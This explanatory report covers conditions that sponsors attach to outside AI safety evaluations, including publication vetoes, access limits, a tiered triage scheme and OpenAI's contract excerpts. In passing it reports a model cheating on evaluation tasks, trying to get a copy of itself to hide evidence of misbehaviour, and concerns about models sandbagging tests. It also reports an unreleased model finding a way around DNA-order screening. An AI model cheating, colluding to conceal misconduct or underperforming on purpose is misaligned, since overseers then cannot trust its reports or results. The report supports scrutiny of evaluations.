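# Sponsor conditions on AI safety evaluations: how to sort, negotiate and approve them

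## Who attaches conditions to safety evaluations, and why

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, or whether the safeguards around it hold. The tester typically gives the model a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in software or planning laboratory work with a virus, and scores the results. The companies that train the most capable models run many of these tests themselves. They also bring in outsiders, partly because a company has reasons to be lenient when it evaluates its own models, and partly because outsiders may know things about biology or computer crime that its staff do not.

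Outside evaluators rarely have everything they need to test an AI model. Someone else has to supply the model, background information, money or permission, and usually wants promises in return, such as keeping certain facts confidential, showing a draft before publication or not investigating some questions. In this report, a *sponsor* is any party outside the evaluation team that attaches terms to funding an evaluation, authorising it, or supplying the model or information it needs. A *condition* is a term that limits publication, access, methods or scope. The *evaluator* is the team that carries out the work, and a *developer* is a company that trains AI models.

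A sponsor's conditions often determine whether an outside test counts as an evaluation, an assessment or an audit. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) defines an evaluation as one particular test and an assessment as the broader judgment, which may also draw on documents and interviews. An audit is more demanding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic examination by a qualified party, who can then assure others that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

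### What an outsider needs from a sponsor

Which conditions an evaluator can accept depends on the purpose of the assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes three purposes of third-party assessment. In *confirmation*, outsiders check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, asking whether a test measures the right thing, or tracing the reasoning from the results to the claim that a model is safe. For *robustness*, they use their own methods, which can include deliberate attacks on the safeguards, to see whether the developer's conclusion holds under a different test. In *supplementation*, they add expertise or staff that the developer lacks, and they help build internal tests rather than judge claims. A biologist helping to design an internal test can probably accept strict confidentiality, but an evaluator hired to test robustness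 cannot accept a ban on using its own methods.

An evaluator may depend on a sponsor for evidence about a model as well as access to it, as a recent case shows. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on course to lose control of their AI systems. In June 2026, it published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI, the sponsor, provided the final version of the model, a variant described as "railfree", the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), a set-up guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier risk assessment. METR tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated too often for the estimate to be reliable. The result was about 11 hours if cheating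 counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR's main reassurance was still that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond the state of the art. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

Evaluators can sometimes test a model without any company's involvement. METR lists three such evaluations from 2025, of models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families. But an evaluator who waits for a model's public release cannot warn anyone beforehand, and Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally. They may also publish less about risks to avoid helping criminals, and more capable models may deliberately underperform in tests, which is hard to detect from their final answers alone.

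Assessors also need money, because running a large model through long tasks is expensive. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment or credit for using its models, though some decline. It states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that no payment depends on the results. Assessors also need permission when a model is not yet on sale or when the law makes the test material secret.

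The parties put all this into a contract, usually with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep specified information secret. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers write these contracts case by case and that the public rarely sees the terms. The contract normally settles what counts as confidential, who may publish what and who reviews it first, how the evaluator must protect the material, who pays, and who owns the finished work.

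### The first pilots

Under such terms, an outside test may fall well short of an audit, as METR's earliest work with developers shows. In March 2023, when METR was still a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), it reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people took these tests for audits, but METR later wrote that no one should consider it to have audited either model, and called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under an NDA and had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies. No one had formally committed to using the findings in release decisions.

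METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It quoted OpenAI's account that ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen examples) and never had the version that OpenAI released. That version could handle longer texts and solved problems better, and both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that nobody could judge the risk reliably until ARC had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning.

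Three years later, METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's raw reasoning and reports of incidents inside OpenAI. Control over publication had changed less than access had. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the post.

### Four kinds of sponsor

Developers are the most visible sponsors because they own the models, and OpenAI's role in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation is typical. Governments bring legal authority, public money and secret information. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both run pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model before its public release. Brundage and colleagues report that these evaluations have found safety problems that developers then fixed. A government may also be just a client of an evaluator.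 The European AI Office, for example, pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

Funders give money but may never work with a model themselves. METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. It says independent funding leaves it free to choose promising research. A grant can also restrict that freedom, for example if the donor will pay only for work on biological weapons.

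Research partners have a test, data or a skill that the evaluator wants. METR (2026) says, in describing how it protects confidential information, that research organisations sometimes give it non-public access, as developers and governments do. A partner who has written test questions has good reason to keep them private, because a model trained on the questions will score higher than its ability warrants.

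One organisation can hold several of these roles. The AI Security Institute is both a partner of METR and one of its donors. OpenAI supplies models to its assessors and also pays many of them.

Developers both set conditions and accept them. When OpenAI or Anthropic invites an evaluator in, the company is the sponsor and its lawyers draft the terms. When a developer's safety team wants a government's classified expertise, a foundation's grant or a university's private test, the team is asked to sign the other side's terms. The second case is realistic, since the Frontier Model Forum singles out classified subjects as an area where developers may lack both the data and the expertise, and OpenAI refers to testing partnerships with CAISI in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. In such an arrangement, the government may be able to decide what a company can disclose about its own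 model. Most of the published detail concerns the conditions developers set, and much less is public about those they accept. A company's lawyers would probably resist an approval right in a ministry's contract, even if they routinely ask evaluators to accept one, but the clause affects readers who want to know the test results in the same way whichever side drafts it.

### Four kinds of condition

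A publication condition limits what the evaluator may publish, when, or with whose consent. An access condition limits what the evaluator may see or use. A methods condition governs how the evaluator tests, and a scope condition governs which questions the evaluator may ask.

One investigation illustrates three of these. Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes METR's account of the terms. Anthropic could remove anything it liked from the public report (publication). In a small number of cases, it withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive (access). METR's interviews with key staff, about 15 in all, were limited to a wide but predefined range of subjects that excluded particularly sensitive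 ones (scope).

One condition on methods comes from OpenAI, which asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI says that a model tested through a bare interface, without the tools ordinary users have, may look less capable than it is. A minimum like this can improve a test, and it leaves evaluators free to add their own methods. A requirement to use only Codex would prevent them from learning what they would find with a different set-up.

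These categories overlap. An evaluator who cannot see a company's records of past incidents cannot answer questions about them, so a limit on access also limits the evaluation's scope, even if no clause forbids those questions.

### Good reasons and reasons for concern

Most conditions have a legitimate purpose. The clearest is protecting trade secrets, and METR itself calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosures. Conditions also protect unreleased products, because rivals would benefit from knowing what is coming and when. METR assigns information to six levels of confidentiality and refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Security matters most when a sponsor shares a model with weakened safeguards, because a thief could use it immediately.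 Some findings are themselves dangerous, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how an attacker might use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Accuracy is also a good reason, though it justifies less than sponsors sometimes claim. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections in response to their comments. The companies had approved the use of their non-public information beforehand, but they had no right to approve the report itself. An evaluator can therefore check its facts through publication review, in which the sponsor reads and comments within a fixed time. Publication approval, which lets the sponsor block a report by withholding consent, needs a justification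 beyond accuracy.

The most common worry is that a condition will hide a finding. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages on Anthropic's research, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and might give others a road map for going faster. Both reasons may be sound, but outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered because Anthropic removed the evidence that would settle it. METR was still able to publish an unwelcome conclusion, that Anthropic's own public risk report of August understated the acceleration, although the redactions prevented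 readers from checking it.

Conditions can also narrow an evaluation's question before testing starts. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A narrowed question is harder to spot than a blacked-out paragraph because it leaves no visible gap in the report.

An evaluator's dependence on its sponsor can also influence an evaluation, even if no contract clause mentions it. METR has been unusually open about this. Its work relies on good relations with the companies, which affected both the design of its four-company assessment (participants could withdraw without the public learning of it) and its willingness to contest redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. No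 company had to demand those omissions, and a lawyer would not have predicted them from the contract.

In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI formally had the power to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR told readers not to regard the evaluation as robust oversight. Anyone deciding whether to sign should judge a condition by what it permits. The sponsor's good conduct so far is somewhat reassuring, but staff change, and the next finding may be much more awkward for the sponsor.

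### The order of work

There appears to be no published procedure for dealing with these conditions. The sequence below is a proposal that draws on published contracts, evaluators' accounts of their own work, and older practice in universities and medicine. It works equally well for evaluators and developers.

1. Read the whole agreement, definitions included, and list every term that limits publication, access, methods or scope. Definitions can do much of the restricting. In contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, "Confidential Information" covers whatever an unreleased model produces.
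2. Sort the terms by the harm they could do, before anyone starts to argue over wording. This is triage, and it keeps a harmless rule about logos from taking up the week that a veto over publication deserves.
3. Examine the doubtful terms with people who understand them. A lawyer can say what a clause permits, but it takes a scientist to say whether a limit on access ruins the test.
4. Negotiate. Often the aim is a carve-out, a stated exception to a condition, such as freedom to report a serious danger to the authorities.
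5. Approve or refuse what remains. The most harmful terms should go to someone with more authority than the project team, or more independence from it, a step known as escalation.
6. Disclose the conditions alongside the results, as METR did at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluator has to secure the right to do this during the negotiation, because the agreement may make its own terms confidential, as OpenAI's published excerpts do.

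## Sorting conditions by risk before signing

The triage scheme in this section combines ideas from several sources, and nobody has tested whether it identifies the agreements that go wrong. Its structure comes from university research offices, which face a similar problem when a company or ministry pays for a study and wants some control over the results. Its questions come largely from difficulties that METR and other evaluators have described.

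### How universities classify contract terms

Many American universities start from a list of "troublesome clauses". *Troublesome Clauses* (Hardy and McKeown, 2008) applies the phrase to sponsors' restrictions on publishing findings, on the participation of foreign researchers, and on other access to a project or its results. Iowa State University's *Troublesome Contract Clauses* is much broader. Its 28 entries are in roughly alphabetical order, so the list helps staff spot a clause but not judge how much it matters. Central Michigan University adds a rough grading. Its research office may approve some flagged terms case by case, while others may be illegal or contrary to university policy. The flagged terms include a sponsor's right to approve publications for reasons other than protecting patents or confidential information.

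Other universities grade the whole contract. Kansas State University's *University Contracts* uses a matrix of 11 criteria to sort contracts into three risk levels. A contract is low-risk if it costs less than $10,000, lasts under a year, follows an approved template and fits the low column on every other criterion. The department may then go ahead alone. If the contract misses the low column on even one criterion, it becomes medium-risk and the purchasing office has to review it. A contract is high-risk if it involves any exchange of data, software, a safety or security risk, a foreign party or a risk to the university's reputation. Reviewers such as lawyers, IT staff and compliance staff then review it.

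Texas Tech University's *Contract Risk Assessment Tool* has the opposite design. Staff score each feature of a contract, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. A total below 10 means low risk, 10 to 25 medium and above 25 high. Whatever the total, the university's lawyers must approve any contract above $100,000 unless it follows a pre-approved template.

Neither matrix would work for AI evaluations as it stands. The universities designed both mainly for purchases, and Kansas State handles sponsored research under a separate policy. None of the 11 criteria in Kansas State's matrix concerns publication. Almost any outside test of an AI model also involves software or an exchange of data, so almost every evaluation would be rated high-risk, which would not help anyone decide which clause to contest.

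The contracts team at Leeds works on research agreements, and its approach is closer to what an evaluator needs. University of Leeds' *Non-standard research* explains that agreements between UK universities and those under European Commission programmes normally get the team's quickest review, which covers only five things: who keeps existing intellectual property, limits on using the results in research, bans on future research, unlimited financial risk (or another trigger for escalation), and a severe restriction or complete veto on publication.

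### Seven questions for each clause

An evaluator can borrow the structure of these schemes but needs different criteria. The following questions apply to one clause at a time.

1. Can the clause hide or change a conclusion? A rule about logos cannot, but a right to approve the report can. A limit on methods can change a conclusion before anyone writes it down. If evaluators may not fine-tune a model, for example, they may report that it lacks a skill that an attacker could bring out with a little extra training.

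2. Does the sponsor alone decide? If a report must be "satisfactory to the sponsor", the sponsor can reject it for any reason. A standard of what a reasonable person would accept is narrower, and a written list of what the sponsor may remove is narrower still. A right to "object" deserves suspicion too. COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), a survey of 20 universities by two American higher-education associations, found that many universities worried about such rights. They feared that they would have to give way to protect future funding. An evaluator who hopes to test the sponsor's next model is in the same position.

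3. Does it expire? The clause needs an end date, or an event that the sponsor cannot put off forever. In one of the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, most confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, though trade secrets stay protected. In another, a model's outputs stop counting as those of a "non-public" model once the company releases it, but the separate duty to obtain written approval before publishing has no end date. Silence matters as well. UIDP's *Contract Accord 3*, guidance from a partnership of universities and companies, recommends that a company should not be able to restrict publication through inaction.

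4. May the evaluator disclose that the clause exists? Several universities insist on a weaker version of this right. University of Maryland Eastern Shore refuses research agreements that would stop it from disclosing the contract's existence, the general nature of the inquiry or the sponsor's identity. Stanford Medicine's *Contract Negotiation* takes a similar position on clinical trials, where neither the agreement's existence nor the identity of the study may be confidential. These policies would still allow a university to keep individual clauses secret, so an evaluator should ask for more.

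5. Does it block a warning to the authorities? Medicine offers a grim example. Relias Media's *Six prime areas for potential problems* quotes an adviser to research institutions who points out that a trial's publication clause can cover any public disclosure. A doctor who discovers that a trial is killing patients may then depend on that clause for the right to speak. One of OpenAI's excerpts permits disclosures required by law or court order, provided that the evaluator tries to limit them. That exception may not protect an evaluator who chooses to warn a government agency when no law requires it.

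6. How grave is the danger under test? A 60-day delay matters little if the evaluation measures how often a chatbot is rude. It matters a great deal if the model can help someone to make a pathogen more infectious.

7. Can anyone undo the harm? A late report can still correct the public record, but if the developer has meanwhile published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. A leaked test may be just as hard to repair, because later models may train on the questions.

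### Four tiers

The answers place each clause in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Decision | Which clauses belong here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept at project level | The clause cannot hide or change a conclusion, except for a short period with a fixed end. The evaluator may disclose it and may warn the authorities. |
| 2 | Accept after a specialist check | The clause may weaken the test, put pressure on the evaluator or leave readers less informed, and a scientist or lawyer has to judge how much. |
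| 3 | Accept only with senior approval | The sponsor alone can hide a conclusion or the evidence for it, but the evaluator may disclose this power and may warn the authorities. |
| 4 | Refuse unless changed | The clause blocks a warning of serious danger, or the sponsor can rewrite a conclusion published under the evaluator's name, or the sponsor can hide a conclusion and the evaluator may not disclose this power. |

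A Tier 1 or Tier 2 clause then moves up one tier if the model might help to kill many people and a mistake would be irreversible. A Tier 3 clause stays where it is, because automatic refusal could leave a dangerous model with no outside test, and senior people should weigh that loss themselves.

OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could tell its readers about this right, so it would be a Tier 3 condition, provided that METR was also free to warn the authorities. If the contract had prevented METR from telling its readers, the right would have been a Tier 4 condition.

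### Why the worst answer sets the tier

As at Kansas State, one bad answer is enough to decide the result. A clause takes the tier of its worst answer, and the agreement takes the tier of its worst clause. Adding up scores would be a mistake because the total can hide a serious problem. Suppose staff score eight clauses from 0 (harmless) to 3 (severe). An agreement with seven harmless clauses and a secret veto over publication would score 3, the same as an agreement with no veto and three minor nuisances scored 1 each.

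Generous access cannot make up for a sponsor's veto over publication. Sponsors may offer one in return for the other, and an evaluator who sees a model's raw reasoning and the company's incident reports will certainly know more, but the sponsor can still keep the findings from everyone else. Access can even extend the veto. The more of METR's evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol came from inside OpenAI, the more of its report OpenAI could have blocked.

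The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took a different view after reviewing 375 agreements between companies and the institutions it funds. NIH's *Developing Sponsored Research Agreements* (1994) says no single point is likely to be fatal to an agreement and advises institutions to look at how the clauses work together. This is a reasonable objection to any rule that lets one clause decide. However, the guidance mostly concerns patents and licences, and a bad licence may delay a drug without misleading anyone about its safety. NIH itself also calls for extra scrutiny of any agreement that meets just one of several thresholds, such as $5 million from the sponsor in a year or a term of more than five years.

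A Tier 4 rating doesn't have to end the project either. COGR and AAU tracked 180 troublesome clauses that the 20 universities encountered in the second half of 2007. By the following May, the universities had negotiated different wording for 84 of them, more than five times the 16 over which they rejected the award. They had accepted 38 as proposed, and the other 42 were mostly still under discussion. The clauses were in US government-funded research, where universities could appeal to a federal policy of openness, so an evaluator negotiating with a private developer may do worse.

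### When clauses combine

As NIH notes, clauses work together, and the combination can make an agreement worse than any single clause suggests. The most dangerous pair is the sponsor's right to approve publication and secrecy of the terms. If the sponsor has only the right of approval, the evaluator can tell readers about it, and they can trust the report less. If only the terms are secret, readers know less about the evaluator's independence, but the evaluator can still publish unwelcome findings. With both, the sponsor can allow only favorable reports, and readers have no reason to suspect it. If four of ten evaluations find a serious problem and the sponsor blocks those four, the public sees only six reassuring reports.

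Both conditions appear in the excerpts that OpenAI has published from its agreements. The company describes the excerpts as illustrations, and they may not all come from the same agreement. OpenAI has allowed disclosure in practice, but under this scheme an agreement with both conditions would stay in Tier 4 until it gave the evaluator a written right to disclose.

Harmful combinations can be harder to see than this. For two of the six questions in the University of Texas System's *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements*, staff have to check other parts of the contract. They look for a clause that gives the sponsor ownership of the data, and for a definition of confidential information that covers whatever the university develops during the study. Either could undermine a publication clause that looks good. The remedy is to add a cross-reference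 to the right to publish.

Confidentiality that lasts until a model's release is another example. It can become permanent, because the developer may decide to use the model only internally and never release it.

Eight clauses make 28 pairs, too many for most teams to discuss. Teams can save time by reading each clause alongside the publication clause and the definition of confidential information, then asking the seven questions again about each combination.

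### An invented agreement with eight clauses

Suppose a developer wants an outside team to test whether an unreleased model can find and exploit flaws in ordinary business software, and a government agency pays part of the cost. The agreement below is invented, and the grades assume that mistakes would be costly but that companies could repair most of the damage.

| Clause | Reason for the grade | Tier |
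|---|---|---|
| A. Outputs stay confidential until the model's release, or for six months at most, except in warnings to the authorities | The delay has a fixed end | 1 |
| B. Access lasts 21 days | The planned tests need 15 | 1 |
| C. The evaluator receives a fixed fee when it delivers the report | A specialist must check that payment cannot depend on the findings | 2 |
| D. The evaluator may not fine-tune the model | The model may look weaker than an attacker could make it | 2 |
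| E. The developer keeps the test prompts | It could train later models on them and spoil the test | 2 |
| F. The government agency may remove security-sensitive detail | The agency alone decides what is sensitive | 3 |
| G. The developer must approve publication after a 30-day review, which it may extend once by 30 days | The developer can block an unwelcome conclusion | 3 |
| H. The terms of the agreement are secret | Readers cannot learn about clause G | 2 alone, 4 with G |

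The low grades depend on details. Without the six-month limit, clause A would let the developer hide outputs for as long as the model stayed unreleased, and it would belong in Tier 3. Clause B is harmless only because the team has planned its tests and knows they fit. If clause C made the fee payable once the developer was "satisfied" with the report, the developer could withhold payment over unfavorable findings.

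Clause D needs a scientist's judgment, because fine-tuning may add little to a test of what ordinary customers could do but a great deal to a test of what a thief could do with a stolen copy. If the evaluation were about biological weapons, the clause would move up to Tier 3. The later section on access and confidentiality rates the severity of particular limits on access.

The two Tier 3 clauses leave room for discussion. The agency may have good reasons to remove the details of a working attack, and readers can still learn that the model succeeded. But the term "security-sensitive" could also cover the fact that the model succeeded. Clause G limits how long the developer may take to review the draft, but the developer can still reject it at the end.

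Clause H puts the whole agreement in Tier 4. The secrecy it requires would also stop the evaluator from telling readers that the agency could remove material under clause F. One added sentence would fix both problems by allowing the evaluator to disclose every condition that affects publication and any use a sponsor makes of it. The agreement would then drop to Tier 3, and senior staff could consider it.

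Replacing words such as "approve" and "consent" with "review", as the University of Texas System tells its staff to do, would remove most of the remaining risk from clause G. The developer would then have at most 60 days to comment, the upper limit of both the 10 to 60 days that the university system suggests and the 30 to 60 days that NIH considers reasonable for protecting commercial rights. Clause G would become a Tier 1 condition, unless the model was dangerous enough for a 60-day delay to matter. Clause F would still need senior approval.

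### Weak points of the scheme

The tiers are approximate. COGR and AAU found that universities read similar clauses very differently. Some treated a clause about export-controlled or sensitive information as a proprietary information issue, while others treated it as a restriction on publication or on foreign researchers. The universities also debated whether one clause from DARPA, a US military research agency, was troublesome. The clause required approval before publication but exempted "fundamental research", and each university had to decide whether its own project qualified. Local circumstances explained some of the variation. A standard Defense Department clause required an official's approval before a university released any information. Universities accepted it as written in 11 cases, all at three institutions that had secure facilities and policies permitting such restrictions.

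Two people should therefore grade an agreement separately and compare their answers to the seven questions as well as their tiers. If the tiers differ, the higher one should apply until they find out why. A disagreement about whether "security-sensitive" could cover a conclusion shows that the term needs changing.

Sponsors can also defeat the scheme, intentionally or not, by splitting a serious condition into parts that look harmless. For example, one clause gives the developer 30 days to comment, another makes it the owner of the results, and a third forbids the evaluator to disclose the developer's property. Each might pass as Tier 1 or Tier 2, but together they give the developer a veto over publication. Part of the arrangement may also be outside the contract, which is why UIDP advises researchers and companies not to make side agreements about publication.

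A good way to find a veto, even one spread across several clauses, is to follow one unwelcome finding through the whole agreement. The team writes the finding as a sentence, such as "the model broke into four of the ten test networks without help", and works out who would have to see it before the public could, what each of them could do to it, and how long they could take. The team should repeat the exercise whenever the terms change, since new conditions can arrive late. In one case that COGR and AAU describe, a university had worked under a subcontract for a full year when the company passed on a new demand from DARPA that the subcontract had never included. Every publication had to carry a warning that it might contain export-controlled information.

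Deadlines are probably the greatest threat to this sorting. In the survey by COGR and AAU, universities took an average of 67 days to negotiate or accept the troublesome terms. The access window in the invented agreement is 21 days, and a developer with a release date will not wait two months to begin. As the date approaches, the project team has a strong incentive to reclassify a Tier 3 clause as Tier 2. Universities felt similar pressure, and when they accepted restrictions, they mostly did so hesitantly and after long negotiations.

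The team can make it harder to lower a tier just because a sponsor is impatient by recording the tiers, with reasons, before negotiations start. After that, a tier should be lowered only if the wording changes or a new fact about the test emerges. Finding out whether the deadline is real also helps, and the University of Cambridge asks how urgent a deal actually is in its own risk assessments. If the deadline is real, the parties can sometimes sign for part of the work. Some universities in the survey accepted a restriction for a first phase only, and their scientists declined to continue if it stayed in place. An evaluator who does the same should limit that phase to setting up and checking the tests, because any findings made under the temporary terms could remain under the sponsor's control.

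## Sponsor review and approval of publications

The publication clause usually determines whether an unwelcome finding reaches readers. People use "review" for several different rights under this clause, from harmless ones to the right to block a report.

### Notice, comment, removal and approval

Suppose an evaluator wants to report that a model broke into four of ten test networks without help. Under a *notice* clause, the evaluator only has to tell the sponsor that the report is coming, and perhaps send a copy. The sponsor can prepare an answer for journalists but cannot ask for changes. A *comment* clause, also called publication review, lets the sponsor ask for changes, and the evaluator decides which to accept.

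A *removal* clause lets the sponsor remove the kinds of material the contract lists, such as trade secrets or, if the sponsor is a government, security-sensitive details. The sponsor might remove the code the model used to break in, but the number of networks should stay. Under an *approval* clause, the evaluator cannot publish anything until the sponsor consents.

| Clause | What the sponsor may do | If the sponsor never answers | Usual tier |
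|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Prepare a response | The evaluator publishes | 1 |
| Comment within a fixed time | Propose changes, which the evaluator may reject | The evaluator publishes at the deadline | 1 |
| Removal of listed material | Strike out specified kinds of information | The evaluator publishes the full text at the deadline | 2, or 3 if the list could cover a conclusion |
| Approval | Refuse consent | The report stays unpublished | 3, or 4 if the evaluator may not disclose the clause |

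The third column is the quickest way to tell an approval clause from the others, whatever the contract calls it.

Contracts can also give a sponsor more power than a veto. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, read the documents of 42 Danish clinical trials that involved companies. In 30 of the trials, the company could review drafts. The investigators could ignore its comments in 14 of those trials but had to comply with them in 13. Binding comments let a company change what investigators report under their own names, while a veto only lets it keep the report from readers, so a clause that makes comments binding would belong in Tier 4.

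### OpenAI's contract excerpts

The most detailed public wording from an AI developer is in three excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025. The first, on publication, lets the evaluator use its own results for research, academic publication and education on three conditions: the use must not be commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and the evaluator must submit the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

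All three conditions apply together, so an evaluator who removes every confidential detail still needs approval. The published wording doesn't set a deadline for OpenAI's answer or list the grounds on which it may refuse. If OpenAI doesn't reply, the evaluator has no approval. Read literally, the word "disclosure" would cover a conference talk or a private briefing for another safety researcher as well as formal papers.

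The same excerpt makes the outputs of "Non-Public Models" confidential, along with any work the evaluator created or discovered by using them. That restriction ends when OpenAI releases the model, but the definition also covers "versions and snapshots", and OpenAI never releases some of the versions that evaluators test. One example is the *helpful-only* or "railfree" model, which has no safeguards and does not refuse harmful requests. Its outputs would stay confidential even after OpenAI released the ordinary version.

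This matters because the unreleased version may produce the most important result. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of whether the model could help someone misuse biology. In one test, the model had to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The launch version refused, but the unreleased railfree version reliably found a known method of evading one commercial screening algorithm, although the method would be inconvenient in practice. Under the wording in the excerpt, SecureBio would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish this result, so either OpenAI gave permission or SecureBio's contract has different terms.

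The second excerpt defines as confidential the information about OpenAI that the evaluator obtains through the work, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. The evaluator's report is therefore confidential as soon as it is written, even if the model is already public. The evaluator may use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. On a literal reading, an evaluator who learned from one test how a model hides its mistakes could not use that lesson to design a better test for another company's model. Exceptions cover information that the evaluator already had, that a third party rightfully supplied, or that became public through no fault of the evaluator.

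The third excerpt, which contains the two-year limit on most confidentiality obligations, is more permissive. Researchers may publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from the version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available, so an evaluator can repeat a test on the public model and publish the new results. The two-year limit helps evaluators much less. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 and its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol less than 11 months later, so a report that waited two years would describe a model that few people still cared about.

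The third excerpt's exception for independent work is also narrower than it looks. It covers information the evaluator's organisation developed without using OpenAI's, but only if the people who developed it had no access to OpenAI's material. A large university could meet that requirement by using a separate team, but a small evaluator could not if its whole technical staff worked on the test.

OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the approval right in the first excerpt isn't limited to those purposes, so the company could refuse for any other reason. Writing the two purposes into the clause would help, although the parties could still disagree about what counts as accurate. For example, a developer might call it inaccurate to describe a model as "cheating" if the model had exploited a mistake in the test. If the developer's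 comments don't persuade the evaluator, the developer can publish its own objection.

### METR's informal understanding with OpenAI

OpenAI used this power on METR's report about its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. When a reader asked what the company had removed, Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions covered some details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone.

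The checklist is the most significant item. METR cannot test whether a developer trained its model to hide its reasoning, so it asks the developer. In its next report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI said, for example, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to conceal misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. When a conclusion depends on a company's statements, their exact wording is part of the evidence, so redacting it can make the conclusion harder for readers to judge even if the conclusion itself doesn't change.

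The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report of November 2025 and the GPT-5.6 Sol report of June 2026 carry almost the same note on independence. Over those seven months, the understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material remained informal, and OpenAI kept the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. By OpenAI's own account, however, the company also reviews for accuracy. The two parties may never have had to settle this difference, but they would have to if a finding were disputed.

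The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report contains both kinds of conclusion. On the measure that METR later used for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model could complete tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes. Anyone with the right tasks could check that figure on the public model. METR also extrapolated from the trend to a worst case of about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and adopted 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. It was confident in that limit partly because of confidential information from OpenAI. OpenAI could have stopped METR from relying on this information in public, and testing the released model later would not have replaced it.

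There is some good evidence that OpenAI tolerates criticism. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR wrote that it had detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It also described incidents inside OpenAI in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. OpenAI approved publication of these unflattering findings. But METR's overall conclusion was reassuring. Neither report contains a finding that OpenAI should not release the model, which would be the proper test of the arrangement.

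### What other developers allow

The best comparison of companies is a November 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer AI. The table, now a year old, shows how eight developers worked with outside evaluators. These are its entries about publication.

| Developer and model | May outside evaluators publish? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, after company review and possible redaction |
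| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tests before release need prior approval; independent tests of the released model do not |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No right to publish listed |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Yes, after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Yes, without approval, once the model is out |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | Nothing listed about outside testing |

The table cannot be used to rank the companies. Some of the entries, including those for xAI and Z.ai, are based on the companies' own survey answers, and xAI did not name its evaluators. "Company review and possible redaction" could mean a harmless right to remove trade secrets within a week, or a right to remove anything at any time. Z.ai's answer seems the most liberal, but it applies only after release, when outsiders can test the model anyway.

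Google DeepMind's entry describes a different way to control a report. Its evaluators chose their own methods, then handed their analyses and raw data to the company. Company staff rated how harmful the model's outputs were and wrote the reports, so the company did not need the right to veto an outside report.

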